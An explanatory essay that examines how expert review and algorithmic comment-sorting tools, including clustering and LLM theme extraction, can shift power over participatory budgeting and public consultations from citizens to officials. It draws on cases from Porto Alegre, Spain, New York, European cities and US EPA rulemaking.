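# How algorithmic tools can make participatory budgeting and public consultation technocratic

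## What do participatory budgeting, e-participation and technocracy mean?

Participatory budgeting is a process in which residents propose projects and decide, usually by vote, how to spend part of a public budget. It started in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in 1989, and thousands of towns, cities and regions have run some version of it since. Many now run it partly online, which makes it a form of e-participation. E-participation means taking part in public decisions through digital channels such as online consultations and proposal platforms. In political theory, technocracy means rule by people whose authority comes from technical expertise rather than from winning an election.

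If a city asks its residents what they think and ten thousand answer, somebody has to read the answers, merge the duplicates, reject the impossible ideas and count the votes. Governments increasingly give parts of that work to software. The work involves choices, such as which comments belong together and what counts as impossible, even though it looks clerical. Whoever sets up the software makes many of those choices. A tool meant to help citizens take part can therefore make the process more technocratic, by giving officials, consultants and engineers more control over the decision than they had before.

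### How a participatory budget runs

When the Workers' Party won the mayor's office in Porto Alegre, it inherited a bankrupt municipality and a disorganised bureaucracy. According to Khutkyy's *Participatory budgeting*, the new administration spent its first two years trying out ways to cope with the shortage of money, reverse its predecessors' spending priorities and give residents a direct role. Participatory budgeting came out of those trials. The original design combined open meetings with reforms to subordinate the local bureaucracy to citizens' demands, so the founders were already considering the power of administrators.

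According to the Local Government Association, which represents councils in England and Wales, the city government first presented the previous year's accounts and its investment plan for the current year. People then spent nine months debating plans for the following year, in neighbourhood assemblies open to everyone and in separate assemblies on particular themes. In July residents elected a Council of the Participatory Budget. The World Bank describes a council of 44 members: two from each of 16 regions and five themes, one from the civil servants' union, and one from an umbrella group of neighbourhood organisations. The council met for two hours a week until 30 September, debated the criteria for allocating money, and revised the draft budget prepared by the planning office and the mayor's cabinet.

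The council had 96 members, including substitutes, according to the development programme IDEASS. Residents elected 88 of them, and the mayor's office had four seats but no vote. Every year the council also reviewed the rules of the process, including its "general and technical criteria". Porto Alegre's delegates therefore debated projects and also had a say in the criteria used to judge them.

Cities that copied the idea changed it a good deal, but most versions share a cycle. Kotanidis and Recchia (2024), in *Participatory budgeting*, a briefing for the European Parliament, set out its phases, which come down to five steps:

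1. Proposal. Residents submit ideas through a website, on paper forms or in workshops. Participants, officials and outside experts then group and refine them.
2. Feasibility review. Officials or consultants judge whether each proposal is legal, affordable and practicable.
3. Ballot. The proposals that survive become the list that goes to residents.
4. Vote. Residents choose online or on paper, and a vote-counting rule (the procedure that turns ballots and project costs into a list of funded projects) settles the outcome.
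5. Implementation. The city builds or buys what won, and residents can monitor the work.

Kotanidis and Recchia list legality, health and safety, and environmental impact among the usual criteria for the feasibility review, but also equality, redistribution and the funders' priorities. Some of these criteria call for political judgement. An engineer can assess whether a slope will hold a playground, but not whether the playground does enough for poorer residents. In the feasibility review, the same people can decide both questions and treat both as matters of feasibility.

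Kotanidis and Recchia also give five features that separate participatory budgeting from ordinary consultation. Participatory budgeting concerns a limited budget, is open to the whole population, is repeated, and includes public deliberation, and its organisers tell participants why they adopted or rejected each project. Many real cases lack some of these features. In the simplest version, residents only vote, often online, on projects that others have already defined.

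By 2019 an international atlas had counted between 11,690 and 11,825 cases of participatory budgeting in 71 countries. A 2018 law made it compulsory in 66 Polish cities. Brazil has largely abandoned it since 2020, and the World Resources Institute's *Porto Alegre* records that the leadership of the city where it began suspended it. The sums vary widely, so arguments about who controls a participatory budget sometimes concern very little money. Paris set aside about 5% of its capital fund, €500 million over five years, while an organiser in New York told Khutkyy that the first round there covered something like 0.06% of the city's capital budget.

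### How an online consultation runs

In a consultation, the government frames a question, people reply, and staff or contractors analyse the replies. The process usually ends in a report, and the government still makes the decision.

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes a public consultation that Cambridge, in England, ran in 2024 on a design code, a set of guidelines for building in its northern neighbourhoods. Residents filled in an online survey and pinned suggestions and comments to places on a map. The city used these to draft five principles for better neighbourhood design, then asked residents to comment on them. It used an AI tool built into its participation platform to analyse the written contributions and generate a report. The council's consultation team estimated that the tool saved about half the time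 this analysis would otherwise have taken. Their estimate doesn't show whether the report was a fair account of what residents wrote.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, calls the parts of government that face the public, such as the survey and the map, the "front office", and internal work the "back office". In Cambridge, residents took part through the front office, but their comments were read in the back office. A resident could therefore follow the process closely and still not see the stage at which several hundred words of complaint became a line in a summary.

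In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. The OECD also says that AI tools cannot repair a disconnection between participation and policy decisions, so a faster summary helps little if nobody intends to act on it.

The OECD sorts AI tools for participation into nine types, drawing on 50 cases from 22 countries, and some of them (translation, transcription) mainly help people to take part at all. For the question of who decides, four points of entry matter most:

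- Sorting comments: software assigns each contribution to one or more themes, or groups similar texts without fixed categories, so that officials can count and summarise them.
- Drafting and screening proposals: software helps residents to write a proposal, or helps officials to merge, check and reject what residents have written.
- Counting votes: an algorithm applies the vote-counting rule, and different rules can fund different projects from the same ballots.
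- Voting on behalf of absent people: an AI model estimates what somebody who did not vote would have chosen, and supplies that choice.

### What political theorists mean by technocracy

The political scientists Eri Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella, writing about public attitudes for the London School of Economics (2016), described a technocratic view as one in which political power derives from technical expertise instead of elections and competition between parties. Respondents might have a central bank, a cabinet of experts or the civil service in mind, but in each case authority rests on expertise. This meaning is more exact than the everyday one, in which "technocratic" is often just an insult for anything dry or bureaucratic.

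In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Bertsou and Caramani (2020) surveyed nine European countries to measure three parts of technocratic attitudes: elitism, anti-politics (hostility to ordinary politics) and expertise (the belief that skilled and knowledgeable people would do better than politicians). Technocratic citizens and populists hold opposing views on elitism but share the hostility to ordinary politics. About 12% of citizens fitted the full technocratic profile, with larger shares in southern and eastern Europe. Support for expertise extended far beyond that group and was also strong among citizens with populist attitudes.

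Many people would happily give experts some power, so technocracy need not be imposed on an unwilling public. But they may want to keep the final decision. König, in a study of German attitudes to AI in politics, cites 2021 work by Bertsou in which citizens wanted independent experts to design and carry out policies but not to make the decision itself. In a participatory budget, that would mean engineers review proposals for feasibility and leave the vote to citizens, though a strict enough review can settle the outcome before anyone votes.

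Bertsou and Zenklusen compare technocracy, which is decision-making led by experts, with the use of AI in public decisions in "Democracy and Technocracy in the Age of AI", a forthcoming handbook chapter. According to the summary in the handbook's introduction, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), AI, like technocracy, may shift decisions away from citizens and elected representatives. Both are meant to produce efficient outcomes based on evidence. They differ in accountability, because AI can make it harder to understand a public decision, question it and hold anyone responsible for it.

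The distinction is sound up to a point. A planner who rejects a proposal for a bus shelter can come to a meeting and explain the decision to the person who proposed it. If a program files the same proposal under the wrong heading, it gives no reason for the error, and the staff who run it may be unable to reconstruct one. But a planner's private judgement can also be thoroughly opaque, and nobody can rerun that judgement on the same proposals with one assumption changed. Outsiders can do this with software if the government publishes enough about it. Part of the opacity that Bertsou and Zenklusen attribute to AI may therefore come from what governments choose to disclose. In participation, the two kinds of rule are also seldom fully separate, since an official or contractor generally chooses the tool, adjusts it and interprets the output.

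People who trust experts do not seem to automatically trust a machine in their place. König found that Germans were sceptical overall about using AI in politics, and the results contradicted the idea that a technocratic view of democracy explains who accepts it.

### What counts as a technocratic shift

A technocratic shift happens when a choice that citizens could make or contest passes to people whose authority rests on technical competence, or to tools they run. If officials always wrote the categories for a consultation and now write them into a program, the arrangement may be technocratic, but the program did not make it so. A shift can also happen when residents lose the ability to object to how comments are sorted, even if they never sorted the comments themselves.

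Three other things often go by the same name.

Politicians sometimes overrule citizens. SDG16+, a project on the United Nations' goals for peaceful and just societies, reports that in 1993 a politician in Porto Alegre tried to divert road-repair money from a project in the Lomba do Pinheiro region that the participatory budget had already approved. Community delegates stopped the diversion on the grounds that the public had voted. The politician was using political power and claimed no special competence, and the same is true of the city leadership that later suspended the whole process.

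Poor access keeps some people out of participatory budgeting. Kotanidis and Recchia report that young people, migrants and people on lower incomes often do not take part, and that language is one barrier. Khutkyy is more positive, quoting a New York organiser who says marginalised groups turn out better for participatory budgeting than for local elections. However, the two accounts draw on different places, and the organiser is not a neutral source. This exclusion changes whose wishes enter the process, and it can happen even when residents control the budget completely.

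If a program puts 200 of 10,000 comments under the wrong theme, and the people who wrote them can see this and get it corrected, the problem is little more than a software error. But even an accurate program can be part of a technocratic shift if citizens used to have a say in the classification scheme and no longer do. Suppose a resident complains that noise from bars keeps the children awake, and the program files the complaint under "night-time economy", as instructed. The label is correct under the official scheme, but it turns the complaint into a point about business.

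Real cases mix these problems. An error that nobody outside the office can detect may also be evidence of a shift in power, since outsiders can no longer notice it and object. The remedies still differ. A better model fixes a bug, and translation and outreach help with access, but neither restores people's power to decide.

### Four questions for each case

The definition is abstract, so it helps to put the same four questions to every deployment.

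1. Who sets the categories or options? This covers the themes of a consultation, the criteria of a feasibility review, the list on a ballot and the choice of vote-counting rule.
2. Can citizens see how this was done? A published list of themes is a start. Seeing where one's own comment went, and why, is a good deal more.
3. Can they reverse it? Officials can check a tool's output with great care and still leave the person who wrote the comment with no way to object.
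4. Would the result have differed without the tool? If not, the software is a poor suspect, however opaque it may be.

Porto Alegre at its height is a reasonable baseline. It used no algorithm, elected delegates reviewed the criteria every year, budget discussions took place in open assemblies, and delegates could block attempts to move the money. Cambridge is much harder to assess from the OECD's account, which gives the time saved but not who decided the themes of the report, whether residents could trace or challenge how their comments were handled, or whether staff reading every comment by hand would have written the same report.

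Gaps like these are common, especially about whether the tool changed the result. Finding out requires comparing the tool's results with people's reading of the same comments, a count of the same ballots under another rule, or the same city's results before it bought the software. It also requires a realistic account of what officials did before. If an office used to discard a third of all proposals by hand and now discards the same third with a program, it has taken no additional power from citizens.

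## How much did officials and experts already decide without algorithms?

Officials screened citizens' proposals long before they had software for it, and in some places only about one in ten reached the ballot. Some of the best evidence comes from Spain, where researchers studied several dozen ordinary local processes to find out who had judged the proposals and whether the people who made them could see it happening.

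### Who reviewed proposals in 38 Spanish processes

The team sampled processes from Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid, choosing at random within categories where they had a choice. They wanted ordinary cases because earlier research had focused heavily on famous successes. Every process ran between 2007 and 2011 and ended in proposals to a local authority. In 2014 the researchers read the official records and held 162 interviews with local officials, politicians from government and opposition, and members of civil society. They asked how and when experts had assessed the proposals.

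"Experts" here meant the council staff and hired consultants who judged whether a proposal was feasible, such as a municipal architect reviewing a plan for a sports centre. Nine of the 38 processes had no such experts. In 15, experts assessed the proposals openly, either alongside participants or at a stage where participants could check and challenge their work. In the remaining 14, experts could alter or drop proposals without oversight by participants, often after the public part was over.

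The type of process made a big difference:

| Type of process | Open expert review | Expert review without oversight | No expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory budgeting | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategic planning | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Other permanent processes | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Other temporary processes | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Strategic planning means drawing up a long-term plan for a town, or for a subject such as education or gender equality. The planners tended to treat public meetings as a source of ideas to filter later, when they wrote the plan. In one small town near Granada, two consultants spent three months collecting views through questionnaires, workshops and interviews, then wrote a gender equality plan with 24 recommendations that are hard to trace back to anything a resident proposed. One of the consultants said the process had no stage for checking how they applied their expertise, because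 everyone had assumed from the start that consultants needed some flexibility.

The processes without experts were mostly simple and cheap. For example, a town near Barcelona had a Council of Wise Women, open to any local woman aged 60 or over, whose members could propose whatever they liked. No experts reviewed their proposals, but the members still decided very little because the town hall didn't have to act on any of them.

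All 14 processes with unsupervised review mixed individual citizens with organised associations, and many combined several ways of collecting opinions. Councils may have hidden the review to keep control, or they may have had a lot of incompatible material and no plan for combining it, so somebody in an office had to sort it out. The researchers did not rule out either explanation. Governments now buy software to handle the same kind of material, so some of the sorting it takes over was already invisible to residents.

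### Two Spanish towns

The best example of open review is a town of 5,000 to 10,000 people in Girona province, where residents decided about half of the municipal budget. From 2003, eight neighbourhood assemblies and ten thematic ones met every autumn. Anyone aged 16 or over on the local register could attend. Each assembly listed up to ten proposals in order of priority and sent two representatives to a Council of Citizens, which settled the final list.

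Experts advised the citizens at two stages. Before the assemblies chose their proposals, advisory councils of politicians, officials, residents and local associations worked through the details of a subject, which is difficult to do in a room of several hundred people. Later, a Technical Office of councillors and officials advised the Council of Citizens on its draft and could recommend changes. The experts had plenty of influence in this town, but they had to persuade the citizens, who could ignore their advice at both stages.

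In a larger town near Madrid, with more than 50,000 inhabitants, the process looked fairly similar from the outside. Residents sent in ideas in spring by website, email, post or paper ballot, municipal departments assessed them, and residents ranked a list of proposals in autumn. For the 2011 budget, residents submitted 900 proposals and the departments returned a list of 81. Staff had grouped the suggestions first, so some of the missing 819 were probably duplicates merged into other proposals. But the departments never explained the cuts to the people whose ideas were dropped. The researchers learned how the filtering worked only by interviewing the officials.

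They described this process as a consultation over a budget line, not as a participatory budget. The distinction is defensible, but it is a reason to be a little wary of the table. If a process with proposals, a technical screen and a public vote doesn't count as participatory budgeting when officials control it too tightly, the good record of participatory budgeting depends partly on how it is defined. With only eight participatory budgets in the sample, reclassifying one or two cases would noticeably change the results.

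Officials could also choose again after the process was over, when they decided what to do with the proposals. As part of the same project, *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) followed 571 proposals to see whether the authority carried them out fully, carried them out in part or in altered form, or dropped them. Differences between the towns, such as wealth and population, had no significant effect. Participatory budgeting and better-run processes did improve a proposal's chances, but the proposal itself mattered most. Authorities were more likely to act on ideas that were cheap, fitted existing policy and already had support inside the town hall.

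Tight budgets explain some of this, since cheap projects are easier to build. The effect of fitting existing policy is more troubling, because it suggests that councils used participation to collect support for what they already wanted to do. This evidence has a weakness, though, because Font and colleagues relied mainly on interviewees to say, three to seven years later, whether a proposal had challenged existing policy. By then the interviewees knew what had happened to the proposal, and one that was never carried out may seem more radical in hindsight.

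### New York's volunteers and the city agencies

In New York, residents officially do the screening. Four members of the City Council started participatory budgeting there in 2011 with part of their discretionary funds, and 31 of the 51 members were taking part by 2016–2017. In 2025 residents allocated more than $23 million, according to the Stone Center (2026), a research centre at the City University of New York. Thousands of people pitch ideas at neighbourhood assemblies in the autumn. Over the winter, volunteers called budget delegates research which ideas are needed and feasible, and develop some of them into proposals for the spring ballot.

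Delegates depend on city agencies, which know what a project costs and whether the rules allow it, and which have to build whatever wins. *Beyond Inclusion* (Su, 2017) draws on more than seventy interviews with current and past delegates and 25 long interviews with participants, their allies and staff from every agency involved. It reports that residents began by talking about what their families and neighbours needed most, but the delegates, agencies and council staff all very quickly turned to what was eligible, "feasible" and "reasonable".

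"Feasible" often meant "similar to what we do now". One agency representative told Su that the agency would work with ideas "already within the framework of the types of projects that we already fund". Some agency staff complained that delegates were uninformed, but none could name a proposal they had found unreasonable. A former facilitator, a lawyer who had worked for city agencies, found the process so hard to navigate that she looked for free help from a large law firm. She thought it unfair that she knew how to do this and others didn't.

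One former delegate, a grandfather, wanted to propose something about jobs, but his fellow delegates and the officials told him the idea was too big. He complained that he had been trained to "think small". Putting citizens on the review committee does not guarantee that proposals will be judged differently, since volunteers soon learn what the agencies will accept and start to apply the same test. The council's process also pays mostly for physical projects, which would have made a jobs programme difficult however helpful the staff had been. That restriction came from the design of the budget, not from anyone's technical judgement.

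*Managed Participation*, which concentrates on dealings between residents and agency staff, similarly concludes that disputes over local and technical knowledge pushed deliberation aside. More recently, in *Towards a "PB+"*, a memo addressed to the Mamdani administration in New York, Su (2026) complains that agencies still act as gatekeepers and have sometimes used participatory budgeting to make up for budget cuts. The memo argues for a bigger and more ambitious process, so it is not a neutral assessment. But it also describes how residents who started with a small eligible project ended up changing the main budget. In Su's account, so many residents became angry about the state of school bathrooms during participatory budgeting that the education department doubled its spending on them from $70 million to $140 million.

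An early case from New York also shows how easily someone looking only at results could wrongly blame or credit an algorithm. In one council district in 2011–2012, residents submitted a fifth of all ideas through an online platform, but more than half of the winning projects started there. Most of the district's face-to-face assemblies produced no winning project. Nothing in Su's account suggests that the platform ranked or screened ideas. Across the city, white, well-educated and better-off residents used it most, and Su links the success of online ideas to these residents' advantages in getting a proposal through the process.

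### Dublin, Warsaw and Marseille

*Participatory budgeting in Europe* (McDonough, 2026) covers more recent cases, using interviews in Dublin, Warsaw and Marseille. In the Dublin case, South Dublin County Council offers €300,000 to a different part of the county each time. A project must be new, cost no more than that sum, be deliverable within a calendar year and not qualify for other council funding. A council team checks the ideas against these criteria and puts the eligible ones to a vote.

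Since 2017 residents have submitted 1,125 ideas, of which 126 went to a vote and 62 won funding. Some of the 999 that never reached the ballot presumably duplicated others or broke the rules, so not all of them were choices that staff took away from residents. About 11% of ideas reached the ballot, close to the 9% in the town near Madrid, and staff did the checking in both places. A screening tool could let through the same share and still change what residents get to vote on, if it kept different ideas.

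Warsaw does more of its reviewing in public. For 2026 the city set aside 125 million zloty, around €30 million. Residents collect signatures for a proposal, and city officials then judge whether it is eligible. An online portal publishes the officials' evaluation of each project, including rejected ones. It also lists prices for common items so that residents can estimate costs before they apply. City officials told McDonough that explaining rejections in detail was critical to keeping people's confidence.

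Publishing the evaluations didn't settle every argument. Members of small grassroots groups, who had proposed projects on men's mental health and LGBTQ+ representation, said that officials' decisions sometimes looked inconsistent. They also complained that few voters click through a ballot that runs over several web pages, so projects near the bottom have little chance. Page layout can therefore decide who wins, though it wouldn't normally be called expert review. The complaint about inconsistency is serious, but publication made it possible by letting people compare decisions, which residents near Madrid could not do.

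There is less evidence from Marseille, because McDonough interviewed only one politician and two officials there and presents the city as a short illustration. Officials there decided where and how people could take part, and such decisions can shape a result a good deal before officials read any proposals. They launched the first round in the poorer northern districts and held the vote online, and later blamed the online vote for the low turnout. For the second round they added paper ballots and mobile ballot boxes, and more than 15,000 people voted, most of them in person.

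For the Dublin interviews, McDonough spoke to seven officials and two elected politicians, so the account is biased towards the people who ran the scheme. Residents whose ideas were among the 999 might describe it differently.

### Whose comments changed American environmental rules?

In all of these cases, residents voted or at least proposed projects. Most consultations give them much less say, and it is harder to tell whether their comments made any difference. The United States has an unusually well-documented system for consulting the public on federal regulations. Before an agency issues a binding regulation, it must publish a draft, accept written comments from anyone affected and consider them. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored the record.

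Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, examined how this worked at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They started with 786,197 comments from 2010 to 2022 and chose 36 rulemakings for close study, which had 70,075 usable comments in total. Because a rule can run to 200 pages, they broke each one into separate obligations, such as a deadline, a pollution threshold or a duty to report, and traced what became of each obligation between the draft and the final text.

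Fan and Yao used a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can classify, summarise and write it, to extract the obligations and judge which comments addressed which ones. A simpler program compared the wording of the draft with the final rule and labelled each obligation as unchanged, edited, substantively modified or dropped. Fan and Yao then checked samples by hand without seeing the software's answers. They agreed well with the LLM about which comments addressed which obligations. But the simpler program often labelled a change as editorial when both of them thought it would alter what a company had to do, so they replaced its labels with their own for the finding that depended on telling editorial changes from substantive ones.

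Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 draft obligations (5.6%), and most of the EPA's revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of all others. The difference may reflect commenters' influence, or it may be that controversial rules change more from start to finish. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for those with five or more commenters (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87), so the data are consistent with anything from a slight negative link to a strong positive one.

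Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to whether the EPA revised it. The agency revised 62.3% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter. Fan and Yao take this as evidence that the EPA was not simply adding up opinions. That seems right, but the comparison is imprecise because some obligations had both supporters and opponents, and "revised" covers both tighter and looser limits.

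Fan and Yao's finding about organisations is much shakier. Among heavily discussed obligations, organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of those the EPA only edited, against 57% of those it modified in substance. But the 87% is just 13 obligations out of 15. The government data also didn't show the commenters' organisations, so Fan and Yao guessed from the titles of the comments whether each came from an organisation or an individual. They counted phrases such as "on behalf of" as signs of an individual, though a company's lawyer might well use that phrase. Under a stricter method, organisations formed the majority for only 4 of 111 obligations, too few to compare. It would be unwise to rely on this result until somebody checks the labels.

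Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises before the agency responds, because some people have more time and knowledge than others to find the obligations that affect them and write useful comments. Their figures are consistent with this but don't rule out favouritism within a rulemaking. They also cover only one way to influence an agency, since companies hold private meetings and lobby before the draft appears. The 5.6% figure is the useful one for judging software. If an agency used a program that summarised comments badly, much of the rule would be no worse, because no comment had addressed most of its obligations.

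### Is expert review legitimate?

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to abolish expert review. Councils have to obey the law, and residents can't vote to waive safety rules. Votes for a project that costs three times the available budget are wasted. One member of South Dublin council's staff saw no point in putting up a fabulous structure if somebody was going to burn it down the following week. Screening also has a democratic justification, because putting a project on the ballot implies a promise to deliver it if it wins. In South Dublin, projects that should have taken a year sometimes took several, and interviewees thought the delays could badly damage relations between communities and the workers who had encouraged them to take part. McDonough concludes that failing to deliver can hurt trust more than never having tried.

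This argument justifies having a review but not keeping it secret. The Spanish researchers argue that the presence of experts matters less than whether participants can see and challenge what the experts did. The Girona town had more expert involvement than the Council of Wise Women, yet it gave its citizens far more power. Font and colleagues accept that an authority may have sound reasons for rejecting or altering a proposal, which is why they consider public explanations crucial.

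Open review is more expensive in a big city than in a town of under 10,000 people, since explaining 819 missing proposals takes staff time. A council may decide it can't afford that, but a city's size doesn't make open review impossible. Porto Alegre was a big city, and its delegates reviewed the technical criteria every year. Warsaw publishes its evaluations for a population of about 1.8 million.

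A harder problem is that the right to challenge an expert most helps people who can argue at an expert's level. American rulemaking already has much of what advocates of openness ask for, including a public record, a duty to consider comments and access to the courts, but hardly any of the obligations drew a relevant comment. New York's facilitator needed a law firm. In one round of Warsaw's budget, people with higher education submitted 88% of the projects. Adding an appeals procedure could easily give the same people another advantage.

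Some cities try to address this by bringing in expertise earlier, while residents are still developing proposals. South Dublin sent community workers into neighbourhood workshops to help people develop their ideas. Helsinki has a card game in which players draft a proposal together and check it against the rules themselves, so that fewer people are surprised by a rejection. But as the New York delegates found, helpers may teach people to want only what the administration already offers. McDonough sees a similar danger in Dublin, where staff who worry about trust might steer residents towards projects that are sure to succeed.

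It would help if reviewers said what kind of objection they were making. If a proposal is illegal, residents can reasonably ask which law it breaks, but they can't overrule the law. If it is too expensive, they might prefer to shrink it or give up something else. If it doesn't fit the department's priorities, the objection is political, and in a participatory budget residents are supposed to set the priorities. The departments near Madrid may have had all of these reasons for cutting 900 proposals to 81, but they gave none, so the people who made the proposals couldn't tell which reason applied to theirs.

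## How does software that sorts citizens' comments shape what officials read?

The officials near Madrid who cut 900 proposals to 81 grouped similar ideas by hand. In large consultations, software now does much of this grouping. It cleans the text, removes duplicates, groups the remaining comments, names the groups, assigns each comment to one or more of them, counts the results and often writes a summary. Changing the settings at any of these steps can change what an official thinks people want, even if the program makes no mistakes.

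Suppose a council asks what should change on a street, and 100 people comment, each asking for one thing. Forty want cheaper parking, 35 want cycle lanes, 15 want safer crossings and 10 want benches.

| Operator's choice | Result | Hard to see in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Keep four themes | Parking 40, cycle lanes 35, crossings 15, benches 10 | Nothing |
| Merge the last three as "walking and cycling" | Walking and cycling 60, parking 40 | Which of the three things people wanted |
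| Keep four themes, but drop any with fewer than 12 comments | Parking 40, cycle lanes 35, crossings 15 | Benches |
| Count 25 identical letters about parking as one | Cycle lanes 35, parking 16, crossings 15, benches 10 | 24 people who sent the letter |

These counts are all correct, and "Walking and cycling" is a reasonable heading, since all three requests would help people who aren't in cars. But the people who asked for benches didn't ask for a cycle lane, and a report that 60 people want better walking and cycling could help to justify a lane that only 35 requested. The order of the steps also affects the result. If the operator drops small themes before merging, the merged theme totals 50 and still ranks above parking. If merging comes first, the bench comments count towards the 60, but the official may never read the word "bench".

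### Cleaning the text and removing duplicates

Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, found that the worst errors, and the hardest to repair, came from preparing the text, before an LLM had read any of it. They built a sorting pipeline and tried it on the European Commission's 2025 consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law. About 94% of the 4,325 responses were short comments typed into a web form. The rest came with PDF attachments, which a program had to convert into text. The program then dropped pages with fewer than 30 words, pages that repeated the same few words too often, and lines that appeared on more than 60% of a document's pages. It gave every remaining paragraph a score:

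score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × letters − 0.35 × digits

Each component of the score runs from 0 to 1. The LLM received paragraphs that scored at least 0.50, plus some lower-scoring ones that a fallback rule included so that short documents were not left out. A brief line of plain text that gets 0.1 for length and 0.8 for letters, and has no digits, scores 0.415 overall, so it would not reach the LLM unless the fallback applied.

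The score worked well for ordinary prose but badly for tables, itemised policy recommendations and short formulaic statements. A trade association could therefore lose several items from a numbered list of demands. Web-form comments were not scored, so in this consultation the losses mainly affected organisations rather than individual citizens. Bertaglia and colleagues also kept a record of every paragraph left out of the LLM's input, which allows others to check the omissions.

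Later steps can't recover some of the text that a program misreads. If it reads a two-column page straight across, for example, the sentences stay scrambled. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined a set of American comments on food assistance in which 13 attachments were scanned images that yielded only about 15 meaningless characters each.

How to count duplicates is a more political problem. Of the 1,260 comments in the American set, 475 were near-copies of nine campaign letters. Counting every copy gives more weight to groups that organise letter-writing campaigns, but counting each letter once reduces the 475 comments to nine, even though each person chose to send theirs. A consultation isn't a vote, so neither method is obviously right.

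Even removing duplicates requires a choice about what counts as one. To draw a sample of 40 comments without copies, Najera and colleagues compared the first 500 characters of each comment, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This test treats a campaign letter with a personal story added at the end as a copy, but treats the same letter with a new sentence at the top as original. That did little harm in drawing a small sample, but a consultation team that used the test to delete comments could lose the personal stories.

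### Grouping comments by similarity

To compare texts by meaning, software turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Clustering then groups similar texts without categories fixed in advance, and the operator decides how similar they must be.

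Najera and colleagues reported how changing that setting affected the grouping of 150 distinct labels. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 gave 66 clusters, 0.6 gave 52, and 0.5 gave 36. They used 0.6, then merged clusters by hand until they had 34. They acknowledge that they had no principled way to choose the threshold beyond checking whether the clusters made sense.

One of the clusters contained both "healthy food access" and "reduced food access". Supporters of the proposed rule used the first phrase to praise it, and opponents used the second to warn that shops would stop accepting food benefits. Comments on the same subject can have similar embeddings even when they express opposite opinions. Najera and colleagues noticed the problem and split the cluster by hand, but an official reading only a chart might have seen many people concerned about "food access" and assumed that they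 agreed.

Clustering programs can also leave some comments ungrouped. Maarten Grootendorst demonstrates his popular clustering program, BERTopic, on a collection of old newsgroup posts. It leaves 7,288 posts without a topic, nearly twice as many as it puts in the largest topic. Grootendorst ignores these posts because forcing them into topics could lead to poor results. That is sensible when exploring an archive, but in a consultation the ungrouped comments are answers to the government's question, and they may well include unusual suggestions.

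BERTopic's default minimum topic size is 10, so the ten comments asking for benches would be just enough to form a topic. If one were lost in a bad scan, the other nine would be too few.

### Asking an LLM for themes

Many newer tools use an LLM to propose themes directly. The British government publishes the code of one such tool, ThemeFinder, so outsiders can see the settings. According to its *API reference*, the tool gives an LLM the responses in batches of 50 and asks for the themes in each batch. The LLM then merges similar themes, tidies their descriptions and matches every response to one or more of the final themes, 20 responses at a time.

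Processing comments in batches makes it harder for an LLM to detect a concern that few people share. If 50 of 5,000 respondents raise the same unusual problem and the LLM processes 50 comments at a time, the problem will appear on average once in every two batches. Each time, the LLM has to judge whether a single comment deserves a theme, without access to the other 49.

The merging step repeats until 30 or fewer themes remain or two rounds in a row fail to reduce the number. The limit of 30 is written into the code, although the reference describes this step as having "no artificial target" because the LLM chooses how many themes to produce in each round. A separate function, which the standard run doesn't use, aims for 10 themes and by default returns only those that pass a 10% significance threshold. With 100 comments about a street, benches would fall right at that threshold.

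Two smaller features also affect what officials see. The standard run lists the responses the LLM failed to process when matching them to themes, but not those it failed to process when generating the themes. The tool also flags responses that contain specific examples, data or detailed reasoning. A busy official might reasonably read the flagged responses first, and people who write reports for a living are more likely to have written them.

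An operator can change most of these settings without editing the code, so the published code doesn't show which settings a ministry used for a particular consultation.

The wording of the prompt also affects which themes the software reports. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) describes a tool for studying posts on Reddit, a discussion site. It prompts an LLM for nine themes that "policy researchers would be interested in learning more about". This is reasonable for policy research, but it selects themes by the reader's interests, which may not match the writers' priorities. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), some participants worried that an LLM would suggest themes it had learned from older data instead of themes in the comments. One group's solution was to have people label the comments first and use the LLM only to combine the labels into themes.

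Bertaglia and colleagues gave an LLM a list of seven topics on which the Digital Fairness Act was expected to focus, and instructed it to invent a new label only if none of them reasonably fitted. The LLM put 88.6% of the items it extracted under the seven topics, partly because of this instruction. It produced 1,458 different labels for the other 11.4%. The researchers reduced these labels to 224 by moving some into the original seven topics, clustering the rest and checking the rare ones by hand.

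Many of the 1,458 labels were near-duplicates, such as "Payment Processor Censorship", "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure". Merging them is reasonable, though "censorship" is a more serious accusation than "pressure". The open part of the prompt also let the software identify citizens' concerns that the officials' seven topics would have missed, including age verification and whether people own the digital products they buy.

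Bertaglia and colleagues call such settings "interpretive choices with real consequences in a policy context". They publish both the original and the merged labels so readers can see what the merging changed.

### Naming and counting

In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), researchers extracted 2,480 stories and experiences from survey answers and recorded listening sessions, and grouped them into 190 themes. They first sorted the themes into good experiences, bad experiences, hopes and worries about the future, but later combined bad experiences and worries as "concerns" because they found the difference too subtle in practice. On the imaginary street, "concerns" would cover comments from both someone hit by a car at the crossing last month and someone who fears it might happen.

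For each theme, the software chose three to five quotes that would fit together in a composite story. Each theme had about 13 original stories on average, so most people's words would not appear in the composite. Quotes chosen to fit together are also unlikely to include one from a person who disagreed with the others.

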